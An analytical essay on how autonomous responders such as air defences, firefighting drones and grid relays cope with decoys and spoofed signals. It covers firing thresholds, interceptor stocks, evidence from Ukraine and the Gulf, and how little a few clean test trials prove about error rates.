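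Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*, reports Lithuania's accusation that Russia spoofs signals to send Ukrainian drones into allied airspace. In May 2026 Lithuania counted 36 spoofing transmitters, up from three at the start of 2025, with a range of 450 km. One diverted drone exploded at a Latvian oil depot on 7 May. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down another over Estonia, and the next day a drone alert closed Vilnius airport and sent residents into shelters. Livingstone gives no technical evidence for the individual incidents, so jamming or a malfunction may explain some of them.

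More sensors would not have helped the Baltic air defences dismiss these drones. Radar, cameras and microphones would all have detected a real aircraft, possibly carrying explosives, and shooting it down could well be right even if its owner had aimed it at a Russian refinery. The forged signal had diverted the drone, leaving the air defences with a real danger and a misleading clue about who was attacking.

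Spoofing could also spoil a response to a real threat. A firefighting drone may correctly confirm a fire with two sensors but, because its own position has been spoofed, send a water-carrying drone to the wrong hillside. Patell and Guest suggest that a limit on where a weapon can operate may be easier to protect from deception than a ban on striking first, because the weapon only has to establish where it is. Events in the Baltic suggest that it should not rely on satellite navigation alone for this.

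### What each defence costs

Designers have four main defences against forged signals, and they can combine them.

| Defence | Added delay | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors that use different physics | Almost none if they run all the time, minutes if one has to travel | Real decoys that have every feature the sensors measure |
| Authenticated messages | A fraction of a millisecond on a fast relay network, about half a minute for some satellite signals | Jamming, repeated genuine signals, and data altered before authentication |
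| Active probing | Usually the time for a few signals to go out and return | Real decoys, and forgers who can react quickly enough |
| Consistency over time | As long as the observation lasts | Forgeries that behave like a real threat |

A drone can compare its satellite position with one calculated from its own accelerometers, which a radio signal from outside cannot easily alter, but accelerometer errors build up. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the calculated position off by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 km after ten. The comparison can therefore expose a sudden jump in the satellite position more easily than a slow drift. A camera that matches the ground to a stored map can correct the accumulated error, except in cloud or over open water.

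Authentication shows that a message came from the right sender and that nobody changed it on the way. On a 50-hertz grid, a common format for relay measurements uses 4,000 samples a second, so the equipment has a quarter of a millisecond to check each one, and older devices may be too slow. Galileo, the European Union's satellite-navigation system, offers authenticated data, but the receiver has to wait about half a minute for the key that proves a message is genuine. That delay is acceptable for a drone on a long flight but far too long for a relay. Authentication also doesn't protect against decoys, because a genuine sensor fooled by a decoy still sends an authentic report.

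In active probing, the responder sends a signal that an adversary cannot predict and checks for the right reaction. Yasser Shoukry and colleagues proposed in 2015 that a sensor should switch off its own transmitter at random moments, because any echo that continues must be a forgery. Hocheol Shin and colleagues showed the next year that a forger with faster electronics than the sensor could stop transmitting in time to escape detection. A thermal camera sends nothing out, so it cannot use this method.

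A defender could in principle probe an object's mass, which is hard to fake. If a laser or particle beam gave every object in space the same small push, a balloon would recoil much more than a warhead. American researchers studied this idea in the 1980s, but building a powerful enough beam is very difficult. The Pentagon's budget request for 2022 cut funding for a more modest plan to track and distinguish objects with lasers on drones, according to the American Physical Society.

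Watching for longer is often the easiest defence for a responder that has the time. If a wildfire spreads at 10 metres a minute, a drone that watches for one minute sees its edge advance by 10 metres, while a barbecue stays where it is. The delay also leaves a larger fire to put out. In missile defence, the US National Academies recommended in 2012 that radars and infrared sensors observe the objects together for long periods, so that the defenders could fire, check the result and fire again. However, long observation leaves less time for the second shot. A relay can watch for only a few thousandths of a second, so a forger has much less behaviour to imitate.

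Even when a second check detects a forgery, designers must still choose how the system responds. Suppose a relay receives conflicting current measurements from two sources. If it is set not to trip, an intruder can disable it during a real fault by forging one source. If it is set to trip, the same forgery can cause an outage. Mishchenko and colleagues propose checking the network's measurements against an independent, trusted signal. The relay can then use that signal when the measurements conflict, provided that engineers keep it off the network an intruder might reach.

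## Whether a low threshold invites decoys

An adversary who sends decoys partly controls how often a responder meets a false trigger. If the responder visibly acts on weak evidence, the adversary can make it waste interceptors or reveal its position by firing. The adversary can also crowd the sky until the defenders hit a friendly aircraft, as may have happened over Kuwait in March 2026. Enough false alarms may lead the owner to switch the responder off. American commanders nearly switched off Patriot in 2003 after two mistakes, neither of them caused by an enemy.

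Wasted responses matter most when they use up supplies that are slow to replace. A relay uses up nothing when it trips, and a firefighting drone can refill with water in minutes, but a Patriot interceptor takes years to replace. The best evidence about baiting therefore comes from air defence.

### Forty interceptors and a hundred drones

Suppose a defender has 40 interceptors, each certain to hit, and faces 20 armed drones and 80 decoys arriving in random order. If it fires at the first 40 to arrive, it stops 8 armed drones on average and 12 get through. A classifier that recognises 90% of armed drones and wrongly selects 20% of decoys would pick out 18 armed drones and 16 decoys, so the defender could fire at all 34 and stop the 18 armed drones.

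If the attacker responds by raising the number of decoys to 300, the classifier selects 78 targets, 60 of which are decoys, and the 40 interceptors stop about 9 armed drones. To stop 18 again, the defender would have to cut the classifier's false alarm rate from 20% to about 7%.

| Decoys sent with 20 armed drones | Armed drones stopped by firing at everything | Armed drones stopped using the classifier |
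|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 18 |
| 80 | 8 | 18 |
| 300 | 2.5 | 9 |

Firing at everything is the better rule as long as the attacker sends no more than 24 decoys, but it gives the attacker a reason to send more. Against that rule, 80 decoys let 12 armed drones through. Without decoys, the attacker would need 32 extra armed drones to get 12 through, so decoys are the cheaper method if each costs less than 40% as much as an armed drone. Against the classifier, two armed drones get through with or without the 80 decoys, and the attacker would have to send more than 110 decoys for them to have any effect.

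In this example, a low threshold invites decoys, and a higher one makes sending a few pointless. But the higher threshold lets two armed drones through even on nights without decoys.

### Why the threshold should rise as stock falls

An interceptor fired at one track cannot be used against a later one. The downside of firing is therefore the harm the interceptor would have prevented if the crew had kept it, which depends on how many interceptors are left.

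Suppose a crew must decide whether to fire at each of five tracks, one at a time. Each track's probability of being real is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, and the crew learns that probability only when the track appears. All real threats would do the same harm, every shot hits, and a wasted shot does no other damage. The best thresholds for the first track are as follows.

| Interceptors left | Fire if the track is more likely to be real than |
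|---|---|
| 5 | 0% |
| 4 | 26% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 1 | 74% |

The last row is calculated by working backwards. With one track to come, a single interceptor has on average a 50% chance of stopping a real threat. With two to come, the crew should fire at the first if it is more than 50% likely to be real, and otherwise wait for the second. The crew fires at the first track half the time, when it is on average 75% likely to be real, and otherwise has a 50% chance with the second, so the interceptor's overall chance of stopping a real threat is 62.5%. Repeating the calculation gives about 70% with three tracks to come and 74% with four. Cyrus Derman, Gerald Lieberman and Sheldon Ross solved the general problem in 1972.

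A real crew doesn't know how many tracks are coming. If it expects a short attack but faces a long war, it will set its early thresholds too low.

### Decoys over Ukraine

Russia began sending Gerbera and Parodiya decoys deep into Ukraine in August 2024, alongside its Shahed attack drones. The Gerbera resembles a Shahed but has a light foam airframe. Nearly all the published counts come from Ukraine's armed forces, which have an interest in showing the scale of the attacks and their own success.

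Decoys make up a large and fairly steady share of the drones in these counts. Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) lists 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the rest, about 40%, were decoys. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, puts the share for the same month at 38%. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* gives 35% to 40% for large attacks in 2026. Decoys were still part of an attack by 433 drones on 1 November, according to NV's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026).

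Ukraine has mostly fired at everything it could, because its radar shows a drone's speed, direction and altitude but not whether it is armed. "For us, it's just a point on the radar," an air force spokesman, Colonel Yurii Ihnat, said in Ukrinform's summary of an Associated Press investigation. The air force therefore jams or shoots at decoys too.

Decoys also make the defenders' success hard to measure. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung reports that Ukraine intercepted 81% of the drones in December 2025 and that 987 got through. If all 987 were strike drones, Ukraine stopped only 68% of the armed ones.

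This record fits the idea that a low threshold invites decoys but does not prove it. Russia has other reasons to send Gerberas: they are cheap, and according to Ukrainian military sources cited by RBC-Ukraine, they can find air defence positions and record where other drones hit. Testing the idea would require a similar defender with a higher threshold, and there isn't one. The share of decoys seems to have fallen since late 2024, when the Associated Press reported that they made up most of a typical swarm. By 2026 Ukraine had much cheaper ways to shoot them down, which would make decoys less useful, but Russia had also increased its production of armed drones.

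### Patriots against Shaheds

In the 2026 war with Iran, armed drones had much the same effect as decoys. Iran launched about 1,560 ballistic missiles, 3,770 drones and 28 cruise missiles in the first weeks, according to *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026), a report from JINSA, an American think tank that favours close military ties with Israel. The defenders intercepted over 90%. There seems to be no published estimate of how many of the drones were unarmed.

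*Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concludes that Iran used drones partly to make defenders spend costly interceptors. Drones made up about 71% of the recorded attacks in the first week, a figure based largely on reports from the defence ministries of the countries under attack. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)* similarly describes an effort to crowd the air picture so that defenders would be under strain even with a high interception rate.

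The Gulf states fired Patriots at these drones. Simkins (2026), in *X-Bow out to tackle cost quandary with sub-$100,000 drone interceptor*, puts the price of one advanced Patriot interceptor at $4 million and a Shahed at $35,000, a ratio of 114 to 1. Reason (2026) reports that Ukrainian advisers told The Times of London they were "astonished" to see Arab forces fire eight Patriots at one drone. At Simkins's prices, those interceptors cost about 900 times as much as the drone. The average was far lower, at $20 to $28 in defensive fire for every dollar Iran spent on drones, according to estimates cited by a researcher whom Military Times (2026) quoted.

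These ratios are a poor guide to whether a shot was worth taking, because they leave out the damage it prevented. A Pentagon assessment cited by Cicurel put the cost of one strike on the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain at about $200 million. If a tracked object could do that much damage, a $4 million interceptor is worth firing when the threat is more than 2% likely to be real. But interceptors cannot be replaced quickly even when money is available, so firing one at a drone may leave too few to stop a later ballistic missile.

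American stocks of Patriot interceptors fell fast. *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) cites internal Pentagon estimates from April that the United States had used more than 1,200. Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026) reports that the country received 172 in the 2026 fiscal year, and that CSIS analysts did not expect stocks to recover until 2029. ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026) gives a CSIS estimate that the stock was down by about 65% by late July. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the military had everything it needed. It is unclear how many of these interceptors were fired at drones and how many at missiles.

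Gulf states told Washington they were running so low on interceptors that they had to choose which projectiles to target, according to a CBS report relayed by Middle East Eye. Fox News, citing the JINSA report, says Bahrain may have used up to 87% of its Patriots, and the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait roughly 75%. Qatar said its stock remained healthy, according to To Vima. In July, Park warned in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that the United States and its partners might have to take more risks with interceptions if the fighting grew.

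The Gulf states raised their thresholds only after using much of their stock, whereas the calculation for five tracks suggests that a defender expecting a long war should start with a higher one. But the opening day was by far the heaviest, with 1,206 drones and missiles on 1 March by CSIS's count, compared with 190 to 392 a day for the rest of that week. Firing freely at the largest wave is reasonable if later waves will be smaller, though nobody could be sure on the first day that they would be.

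The depletion of interceptors may also have affected the course of the war. Crissy cites a New York Times report that fear of running out was one reason President Trump put off an escalation in July. Eran Ortal, a retired Israeli general whom Crissy interviewed, cautioned that outsiders could not know whether it was the decisive reason.

### Ignoring rockets that will miss

Israel's Iron Dome, which defends against short-range rockets, avoids many wasted shots without recognising decoys. An unguided rocket follows a predictable path once its motor burns out. Radar tracks the first part of the flight, and a computer calculates where the rocket will land. The battery fires if the rocket is heading for a town or a base, and lets it fall if it is heading for open ground.

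This rule selects targets by how much harm a missed threat would do, not by how likely the threat is to be real. If a mistaken action again does 20 units of harm, the threshold is still 17% for a rocket heading for a town, where it would do 100 units, but 95% for one heading for a field, where it would do 1. In the 2014 Gaza war, Iron Dome intercepted about 735 of some 4,500 rockets and mortar shells, by the Israeli military's count. Most of the others landed where they could do little damage.

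If a defence ignores rockets headed for open ground, an attacker cannot use up its interceptors with badly aimed ones. A decoy needs no warhead, but it has to be aimed well enough to fly towards something valuable. Somebody still has to judge what counts as open ground. In 2014 a rocket killed a man in a Bedouin community in the Negev desert, and civil rights groups objected that the defences treated such places as empty.

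Prediction works much less well against drones and cruise missiles, which can turn. A Shahed flying over farmland may be on its way to a power station. A defender can wait to see where it goes, but waiting leaves fewer chances to shoot.

Middle East Eye describes letting projectiles fall in open areas as a way to save money and interceptors. According to Fox News, the JINSA report found signs that Israel had extended this practice to some more dangerous weapons, declining to intercept some cluster munitions to conserve its more advanced interceptors. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, so the harm from letting one through is not negligible. Israel seems to have judged it smaller than the harm of lacking an interceptor later.

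### Announced, secret and random thresholds

Whether the attacker sends decoys depends on what it knows about the threshold. In the example with 20 armed drones, suppose the attacker will buy 80 decoys only if they let at least three more armed drones through on average. If the defender announces that it will fire at everything, the attacker sends the decoys and 12 armed drones get through. If the defender announces that it will use the classifier, the attacker doesn't buy the decoys and two armed drones get through.

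The attacker has to believe the announcement. Once the attacker stops sending decoys, the crew would do better each night by firing at everything, since that would stop all 20 armed drones. An attacker who expected the crew to do this would start sending decoys again. The defender therefore gains by committing to the classifier, even on nights when firing at everything would work better.

Game theorists call this advantage leadership. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) applies it to an inspector with limited resources who checks on someone with a reason to cheat and falsify data. The inspector can make cheating unprofitable by committing to a plan in advance. Interceptors are limited, like the inspector's visits, and the deterrent weakens when either runs out. The comparison is imperfect, because a cheat hopes to avoid inspection while the sender of a decoy wants the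 defender to shoot at it.

A random rule can do even better. Suppose the defender fires at everything on one night in five, chosen unpredictably, and uses the classifier on the others. Decoys would then let an average of 2.4 more armed drones through, too few to justify using them. Without decoys, the defender stops every armed drone on the nights when it fires at everything, so the average number getting through falls from 2 to 1.6. The rule works even if the attacker knows the odds, as long as it cannot predict which nights the defender will fire at everything.

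Keeping the rule secret helps when the attacker would otherwise design decoys that just exceed the threshold. But an attacker who launches drones every night can watch which ones the defender shoots at. Secrecy also removes the deterrent effect, because an attacker who doesn't know that the defender ignores decoys may keep sending them.

In the simple example, the classifier's error rates are fixed. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) lets the attacker change the evidence. A defender receives a series of readings from either a harmless source, which always behaves the same way, or an attacker, which wants to pass as harmless. The attacker chooses the distribution of its readings from a set of options, each with a penalty. The defender may randomise its decision and wants to minimise a weighted sum of misses and false alarms.

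Their main result is that at every equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender's errors shrink exponentially as the number of readings grows. The rate is the same as if the attacker could use only the option that takes the fewest resources. Roughly, with enough readings the defender catches even a good disguise so often that putting more resources into it gains the attacker almost nothing.

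The result needs several assumptions:

- The readings are independent, can take only a finite number of values, and arrive in a fixed number before the defender decides.
- Every value is possible from either source.
- The attacker has a single cheapest option, and small changes in behaviour change the cost only slightly.
- None of the attacker's options matches the harmless source exactly, and all are far enough from it, by a measure that takes the cheapest option into account.

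The same mathematics covers decoys if we swap the labels, so that armed drones behave in a fixed way and the attacker designs decoys to pass for them. The last assumption then matters most. If decoys and armed drones give the radar exactly the same readings, as Ihnat's description suggests, watching for longer does not help, and the defender needs a sensor that measures something else.

Air defence crews also choose when to stop watching, which the 2019 model leaves out. *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (2022) analyses that case, with an adversary who knows which explanation is correct and can distort the readings in every case, and so can both fake a threat and hide one.

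### When decoys carry explosives

A defender that ignores decoys gives its enemy a reason to disguise real weapons as decoys. Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones* reports Ihnat's warning that Gerberas can carry explosives. In February 2026 UNITED24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian state, reported that Russia had fitted a Gerbera to carry small attack drones, which extends their range. Both claims come from one side in the war, but adding a small warhead to a cheap airframe is not technically difficult.

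Arming a small share of decoys can make all of them worth shooting down. CSIS puts the price of a Ukrainian interceptor drone at $2,000 to $4,000 and, citing Ukrainian officials, its success rate at over 60%. At $4,000 and 60%, each drone brought down costs about $6,700. If an armed Gerbera decoy would do $100,000 of damage, firing at every Gerbera is worthwhile once more than about one in 15 is armed. Firing $4 million Patriot missiles at them would not be worthwhile even if every Gerbera were armed.

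This objection is strongest when defenders treat "decoy" as a type of aircraft. It would be better for them to estimate the damage each track could do, accounting for the chance that it carries a small warhead, and assign a weapon to match. They would still use a gun or a cheap interceptor against a Gerbera heading for a substation, but might not fire at one over open country. They would have to update their estimates often, because the attacker can change the share of armed decoys from one night to the next.

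### Cheap interceptors and guns

If a shot costs less than the decoy it destroys, a low threshold no longer rewards the attacker. The defence analyst Kelly Grieco told Middle East Eye that Ukraine at first used systems such as Patriot against Shaheds, could not sustain it, and turned to cheaper weapons such as the Gepard, which she described as a truck-mounted gun. CSIS reports that Ukraine now uses interceptor drones against cheap threats and saves Patriots for cruise and ballistic missiles.

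By February 2026, interceptor drones accounted for about 30% of the drones Ukraine destroyed, according to an air force commander quoted in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026). Ukraine's defence ministry reported deliveries of nearly 950 interceptors a day in December 2025, when Russia was launching about 166 drones a night. At that rate Ukraine could send several interceptors after every decoy, so the number of interceptors was no longer the main limit. Ukraine still needed crews and radars in the right places, which are harder to produce quickly.

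Cheap interceptors gained the upper hand in the spring, and Russia responded with faster drones, increasing its launches of jet-powered models from about 350 in June to 1,500 in July (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026, *A war of drones*). Many of the existing interceptors were too slow for them. In August, jet-powered drones made up as much as two-thirds of some attacks, according to a Ukrainian Air Force statement reported by Rozouvan (2026, *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*).

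Ukraine's interception rate has since partly recovered. In one week of late November, its forces shot down 77% of jet-powered drones and stopped 91% of other drones, according to General Staff figures in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that on 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the figure for jet-powered drones at 80% and called the remaining 20% a "bloody awful situation".

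Faster interceptors cost more. Simkins describes a supersonic one, designed for use against drones slower than 250 knots, that its American manufacturer offers for under $100,000. That is a fortieth of the price of a Patriot but could still be nearly three times the price of a Shahed, so firing at every decoy would again favour the attacker. Gun ammunition is much cheaper, but each gun protects only a small area, and a country cannot put one beside every transformer.

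Ballistic missiles are the hardest threat to stop with cheap weapons. Park sees no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD, a longer-range American system whose stock the war roughly halved. Against these missiles, the defender still has to ration its shots, and the attacker can still benefit from convincing decoys, such as balloons that could accompany a warhead through space. Cheap weapons help indirectly by sparing the expensive ones, provided the firing rules reserve Patriots for threats nothing else can stop.

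## What tests with decoys can and cannot show

The classifier in the earlier drone example recognised 90% of armed drones and wrongly selected 20% of decoys, but both figures were invented. For a real responder, testers must measure these rates, usually by presenting it with a mixture of threats and harmless look-alikes. The autonomous track of the XPRIZE Wildfire competition did this in public. It was a demanding test of whether drones can deal with a fire unaided, but it provided little evidence of how often they would attack the wrong fire.

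### Three teams in Alaska

XPRIZE's *Finalist Teams Book* (2026) says a system had to find and suppress a high-risk fire somewhere in 1,000 square kilometres within 10 minutes, and leave any decoy fires alone. The 10 minutes ran from ignition, according to the award announcement posted by MyRadar (2026), a competitor in the separate satellite track. EcoPortal's *Durante una prueba, sistemas con drones autónomos vigilaron casi 400 millas cuadradas* (2026) gives 1,000 square kilometres as the maximum area, which may explain why the University of Bristol gave a figure of about 700.

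The finals took place in June 2026 near the town of Nenana. According to XPRIZE, each system had to watch the area for eight hours and deal with up to three controlled fires without human intervention. Mouallem reports that volunteers from the University of Alaska lit the decoys and stood by to put out any fire the machines missed.

Nobody won the $3.5 million grand prize. EcoPortal reports that all three teams passed the detection part and two attacked a fire, but none put one out completely in time. Anduril's system missed its first two fires. With less than two hours of its trial left, the judges let the company choose between withdrawing, demonstrating only its suppression drones, and trying a third fire. It tried the third fire and later won a $1 million bonus for detection, so its system presumably found that fire.

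| Team | Award | Fires | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | $1.2 million, plus the $1 million bonus | Missed two, presumably found the third | Not published |
| Dryad | $800,000 | Found at least one | Ignored all of them, by its own account |
| AURA Foresight | $500,000 | Found at least one | Not published |

Dryad makes the claim in its press release, *Dryad榮獲國際XPRIZE野火獎（XPRIZE Wildfire Award）自動野火偵測與滅火獎* (2026), and adds that its system detected and confirmed the fire within 12 minutes. If it needed all 12, the time limit had passed before any water fell. EcoPortal's headline that the systems distinguished fires from decoys in under 10 minutes is therefore doubtful for at least one team. Dryad's 170 gas sensors would be about 2.4 km apart if spread evenly over 1,000 square kilometres, and in a light wind the gas could take several minutes to reach one.

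XPRIZE does not seem to have published how many decoys each team faced, how close they were to the real fires, or how long each detection took. The rules for the finals also seem to be unavailable, though XPRIZE's competition page listed general guidelines from August 2024 and detailed rules for the semifinals. A team that doused a decoy could not have met the conditions for the grand prize, but it is unclear whether the team would have lost a smaller award.

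A clean record against decoys means little unless we also know how many real fires each system missed, because a drone that never takes off would have the same record. Anduril's system may have ignored the decoys during its first two attempts, but it didn't act on the real fires either.

The setting also made some mistakes less likely. XPRIZE chose a sparsely populated area partly for safety, so the drones would have encountered few unplanned heat sources such as chimneys, bonfires or hot engines. But if volunteers stood beside the real fires as well as the decoys, the systems could not use the presence of people to tell them apart. Outside a test, they often could, because a barbecue usually has somebody next to it.

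### How little a few clean trials prove

Suppose a responder attacks a fraction e of the decoys it meets, and that each decoy is an independent trial. The chance that it gets through n decoys without a mistake is (1−e)ⁿ. The largest error rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. For more than about 30 trials, it is close to 3/n.

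| Decoys ignored without a mistake | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If Dryad's system met three decoys and ignored them all, it could still be a system that attacks more than half of the decoys it meets. Similarly, if Anduril's found one of three fires, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%, by the usual 95% interval.

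A similar calculation works for time. If mistaken actions occur at random at a steady rate, T hours without one give an upper bound on that rate of about 3/T an hour. Eight hours without a mistake cannot rule out a system that makes nine mistaken drops a day. To show that it makes fewer than one a month, a team would need about 90 days without a mistake.

The number of trials needed depends on where the responder will work. If one hot spot in 1,000 is a wildfire and the drone recognises 99% of wildfires, it can mistake no more than about 0.5% of harmless hot spots for fires before the share of its alarms that are real falls below the earlier threshold of 17%. A tester would need about 600 trials on harmless hot spots, without a single false alarm, to show that the error rate is this low.

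Those trials also have to be independent, and 300 trials with the same barbecue are hardly more informative than one. Suppose a tester uses 30 different decoys ten times each, and the results for any one decoy have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 trials then give as much information as about 55 independent ones, and a record with no errors bounds the error rate at about 5% instead of 1%. Using each decoy once and building more of them would be better. Barbecues are cheap compared with the rest of a wildfire trial, so XPRIZE could have learned much more about mistaken actions by lighting 30 in different places.

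### Tests of other responders

Missile defence is among the most expensive systems to test. The American interception test of May 2017 cost about $244 million, so 300 such tests would cost about $73 billion. Interceptors have destroyed 11 targets in the 20 tests since 1999. Even if every test was realistic, that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 32% to 77%.

Many missile defense tests were not independent, because the Missile Defense Agency both develops the system and plans the tests. The interception tests from 1999 to 2002 used one to three balloons as decoys, and critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that engineers had programmed the kill vehicle beforehand with what the warhead and balloons would look like. In December 2008 an interceptor hit its target, but the target had failed to release its decoys, so the hit was good evidence that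 the interceptor could steer but did not test whether it could choose between objects.

A March 2019 test was more informative. The agency fired two interceptors at one missile. The first destroyed the mock warhead, and the second then hit the remaining object it classed as most dangerous. The second interceptor therefore had to select a target from debris that nobody had arranged in advance, though the debris was not designed to resemble a warhead.

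Counter-drone exercises are cheaper and can present many more targets. In June 2024, a Pentagon office tested several manufacturers' systems in Arizona against attacks by up to 50 drones at once, and concluded that no single system was enough. That October, US Northern Command began another series in Colorado, Falcon Peak, to find ways to protect domestic bases. The organisers choose the drones, and the companies know roughly what kind of threat to expect, though it is unclear how much more they learn beforehand.

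These exercises measure misses better than mistaken actions. If nearly everything in the air is a target, a system that attacks everything scores well. Birds and passing aircraft provide some unplanned false triggers, but they are useful only if somebody records each one and checks how the system classified it. Northern Command does not seem to have published such figures for any Falcon Peak exercise.

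Relay engineers can run thousands of trials. A real-time simulator recalculates a model grid's voltages and currents about every 50 microseconds, and amplifiers feed these signals to a real relay. When the relay trips, the simulator opens the corresponding breaker in the model, so the engineers also see what happens next on the model grid. At ten seconds a case, they can run 3,000 cases in a little over eight hours. If the relay made no errors, the test would bound its error rate at 0.1%.

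That bound applies only to the disturbances in the model. Engineers from the manufacturer or the utility choose them, usually from familiar types such as inrush, overloads and faults just beyond the relay's zone, so the relay's designers have normally prepared for all of them. Any error in the model also affects all 3,000 cases, as happened in the Brazilian grid operator's studies before the 2023 blackout. Because incorrect settings cause so many misoperations, the relay on the test bench needs the exact settings it will have in the substation.

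Standards bodies choose and publish the false triggers used to test fire detectors. Under UL 217, the American standard for home smoke alarms, a laboratory broils hamburgers beneath an alarm in its usual position on the ceiling. The alarm must stay silent until the smoke blocks 1.5% of the light per foot. It must also sound before smoke from polyurethane foam reaches 5% per foot if the foam is flaming, or 12% if it is smouldering. An alarm cannot pass just by being insensitive, because the standard tests for missed fires as well as false alarms.

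Laboratories test flame detectors in a similar way with sunlight, electric heaters and welding arcs. They also interrupt the light to make it flicker like a flame. Manufacturers' manuals often state the distance at which the detector stayed silent and whether it could still detect a fire next to the welding. The second result is useful because a detector that avoids false triggers by shutting down near a bright light would miss a fire started by the welder.

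| Test | Who chooses the false triggers | What the makers know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| XPRIZE finals | The organisers | That there will be decoy fires, perhaps more |
| Missile interceptions | The agency that develops the system | A great deal in the early tests, less clear since |
| Counter-drone exercises | Military organisers, with some help from birds | The general type of drone |
| Relay simulations | Engineers at the manufacturer or utility | The types of disturbance, often every case |
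| Fire detector approvals | Standards bodies | The exact procedure |

Advance knowledge of a test can be useful. Smoke alarms should ignore hamburgers, and manufacturers can use a published test to see what to fix. But an alarm tuned to pass the hamburger test may still respond to burnt toast. In Alaska, the teams had known since 2023 that they would face decoys. Axios' *Xprize launches $11-million contest to transform how world fights wildfires* (2023) reported at the launch that XPRIZE was still working out the details of the tests with the competitors. A team that knew the decoys would be barbecues and campfires could have trained its software on those specifically.

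### Why an adversary can escape the bound

Even 300 clean trials with 300 different decoys bound only the average error rate for decoys like those in the test, and an adversary can pick the decoys that fool the system most often. Suppose harmless fires come in 300 equally common kinds, and a drone always attacks one kind and never the others. Its average error rate is a third of 1%. In 300 random trials, there is a 37% chance that the bad kind never comes up and the drone makes no errors. If an adversary discovers that kind and uses it every time, the drone's error rate becomes 100%.

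With 3,000 trials, the tester would almost certainly find the bad kind. But an adversary can build a 301st kind that was not in the test, and no number of random trials on the other 300 can bound the error rate for it.

The same problem arises when real threats change. For example, the early results of Ukraine's interceptor drones were a poor guide to how well they would work against jet-powered Shaheds.

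Published results can also help the adversary, because a table of the decoys that fooled a responder shows which ones are worth building. Testers can reduce this danger by publishing error rates for broad types of decoy and giving the details only to the owner and the manufacturer. But withholding the details makes it harder for outsiders to judge the test, so someone independent of the manufacturer should have access to the full results.

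### Reporting both kinds of error

A tester should report misses and mistaken actions together at several thresholds. The next table uses invented results for a drone at three settings. The last three columns give the expected cost per real fire in places with different numbers of harmless fires, again with M at 100 and F at 20.

| Threshold | Real fires missed | Harmless fires attacked | 1 harmless fire per real one | 10 per real one | 100 per real one |
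|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 8% | 3.6 | 18 | 162 |
| Middle | 8% | 1.5% | 8.3 | 11 | 38 |
| High | 25% | 0.1% | 25 | 25 | 27 |

The low threshold is best in a remote forest where hardly anyone lights a fire, and the high one is best near a busy campsite. A fire service that knew only the drone's overall accuracy, or its results at the middle setting, could not work out which threshold to use in each place.

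The tester doesn't need three sets of trials to collect these figures if the drone's software records the probability it assigns to each fire. The tester can then calculate what the drone would have done at any threshold. This works less well when the threshold also determines where the drone flies, because a drone that had ignored the first signal would not have taken the later pictures.

### Decoys from a separate team

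Testers need someone to play the adversary to learn how a responder copes with one. A team independent of the manufacturer can try a decoy, see how the responder reacts, improve the decoy and try again. Pentagon policy already requires tests of autonomous weapons to account for opponents who take countermeasures.

Such a team should report how many attempts it made and how much money it spent, rather than an error rate. Its decoys are not a random sample of what the responder will meet in service, so the share that work is a poor estimate of how often the responder will err there. If the team fools a firefighting drone on its fourth try with $50 worth of equipment, a real adversary probably can too. If it fails after 200 tries, a more skilled or better-funded team may still succeed.

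Random trials that produce no errors give an upper limit on the error rate for ordinary look-alikes. Tests by an adaptive team complement them by showing what a determined adversary can do, since such an adversary could achieve at least as much as the team did.

The team also needs to be free to choose its own tactics. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American war game, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side. He sent messages by motorcycle instead of radio and attacked the American fleet with cruise missiles and small boats, sinking 16 ships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what his forces could do, for example by ordering them to switch on air defence radars that the Americans could then destroy. He gave up his command in protest. The organisers had some reason to restart, since thousands of troops were waiting to practise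 other things, but the rest of the game was poor evidence of how the American plan would fare against an opponent free to choose its tactics.

After each round, the manufacturer can retrain its software on the decoys that worked. That improves the responder, but testers can no longer use those decoys to measure how it handles unfamiliar ones. The independent team should keep some decoys secret from the manufacturer and save them for a final trial.

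### Recording decisions without acting

A responder can also run in service with its ability to act disabled, which engineers often call shadow mode. The software decides as usual and records what it would have done, while people or older equipment handle real events.

The great advantage of shadow mode is that it tests the system on the false triggers it will meet in service, at their natural frequency. Suppose a fire service runs drone systems in shadow mode at 20 bases for 90 days, and none of them would have dropped on a harmless fire. If errors at different bases are independent, those 1,800 days of observation put an upper bound on the average rate of about one mistaken drop per base every 600 days. By comparison, the eight hours without a mistake in Alaska could not rule out a rate of nine mistaken drops a day.

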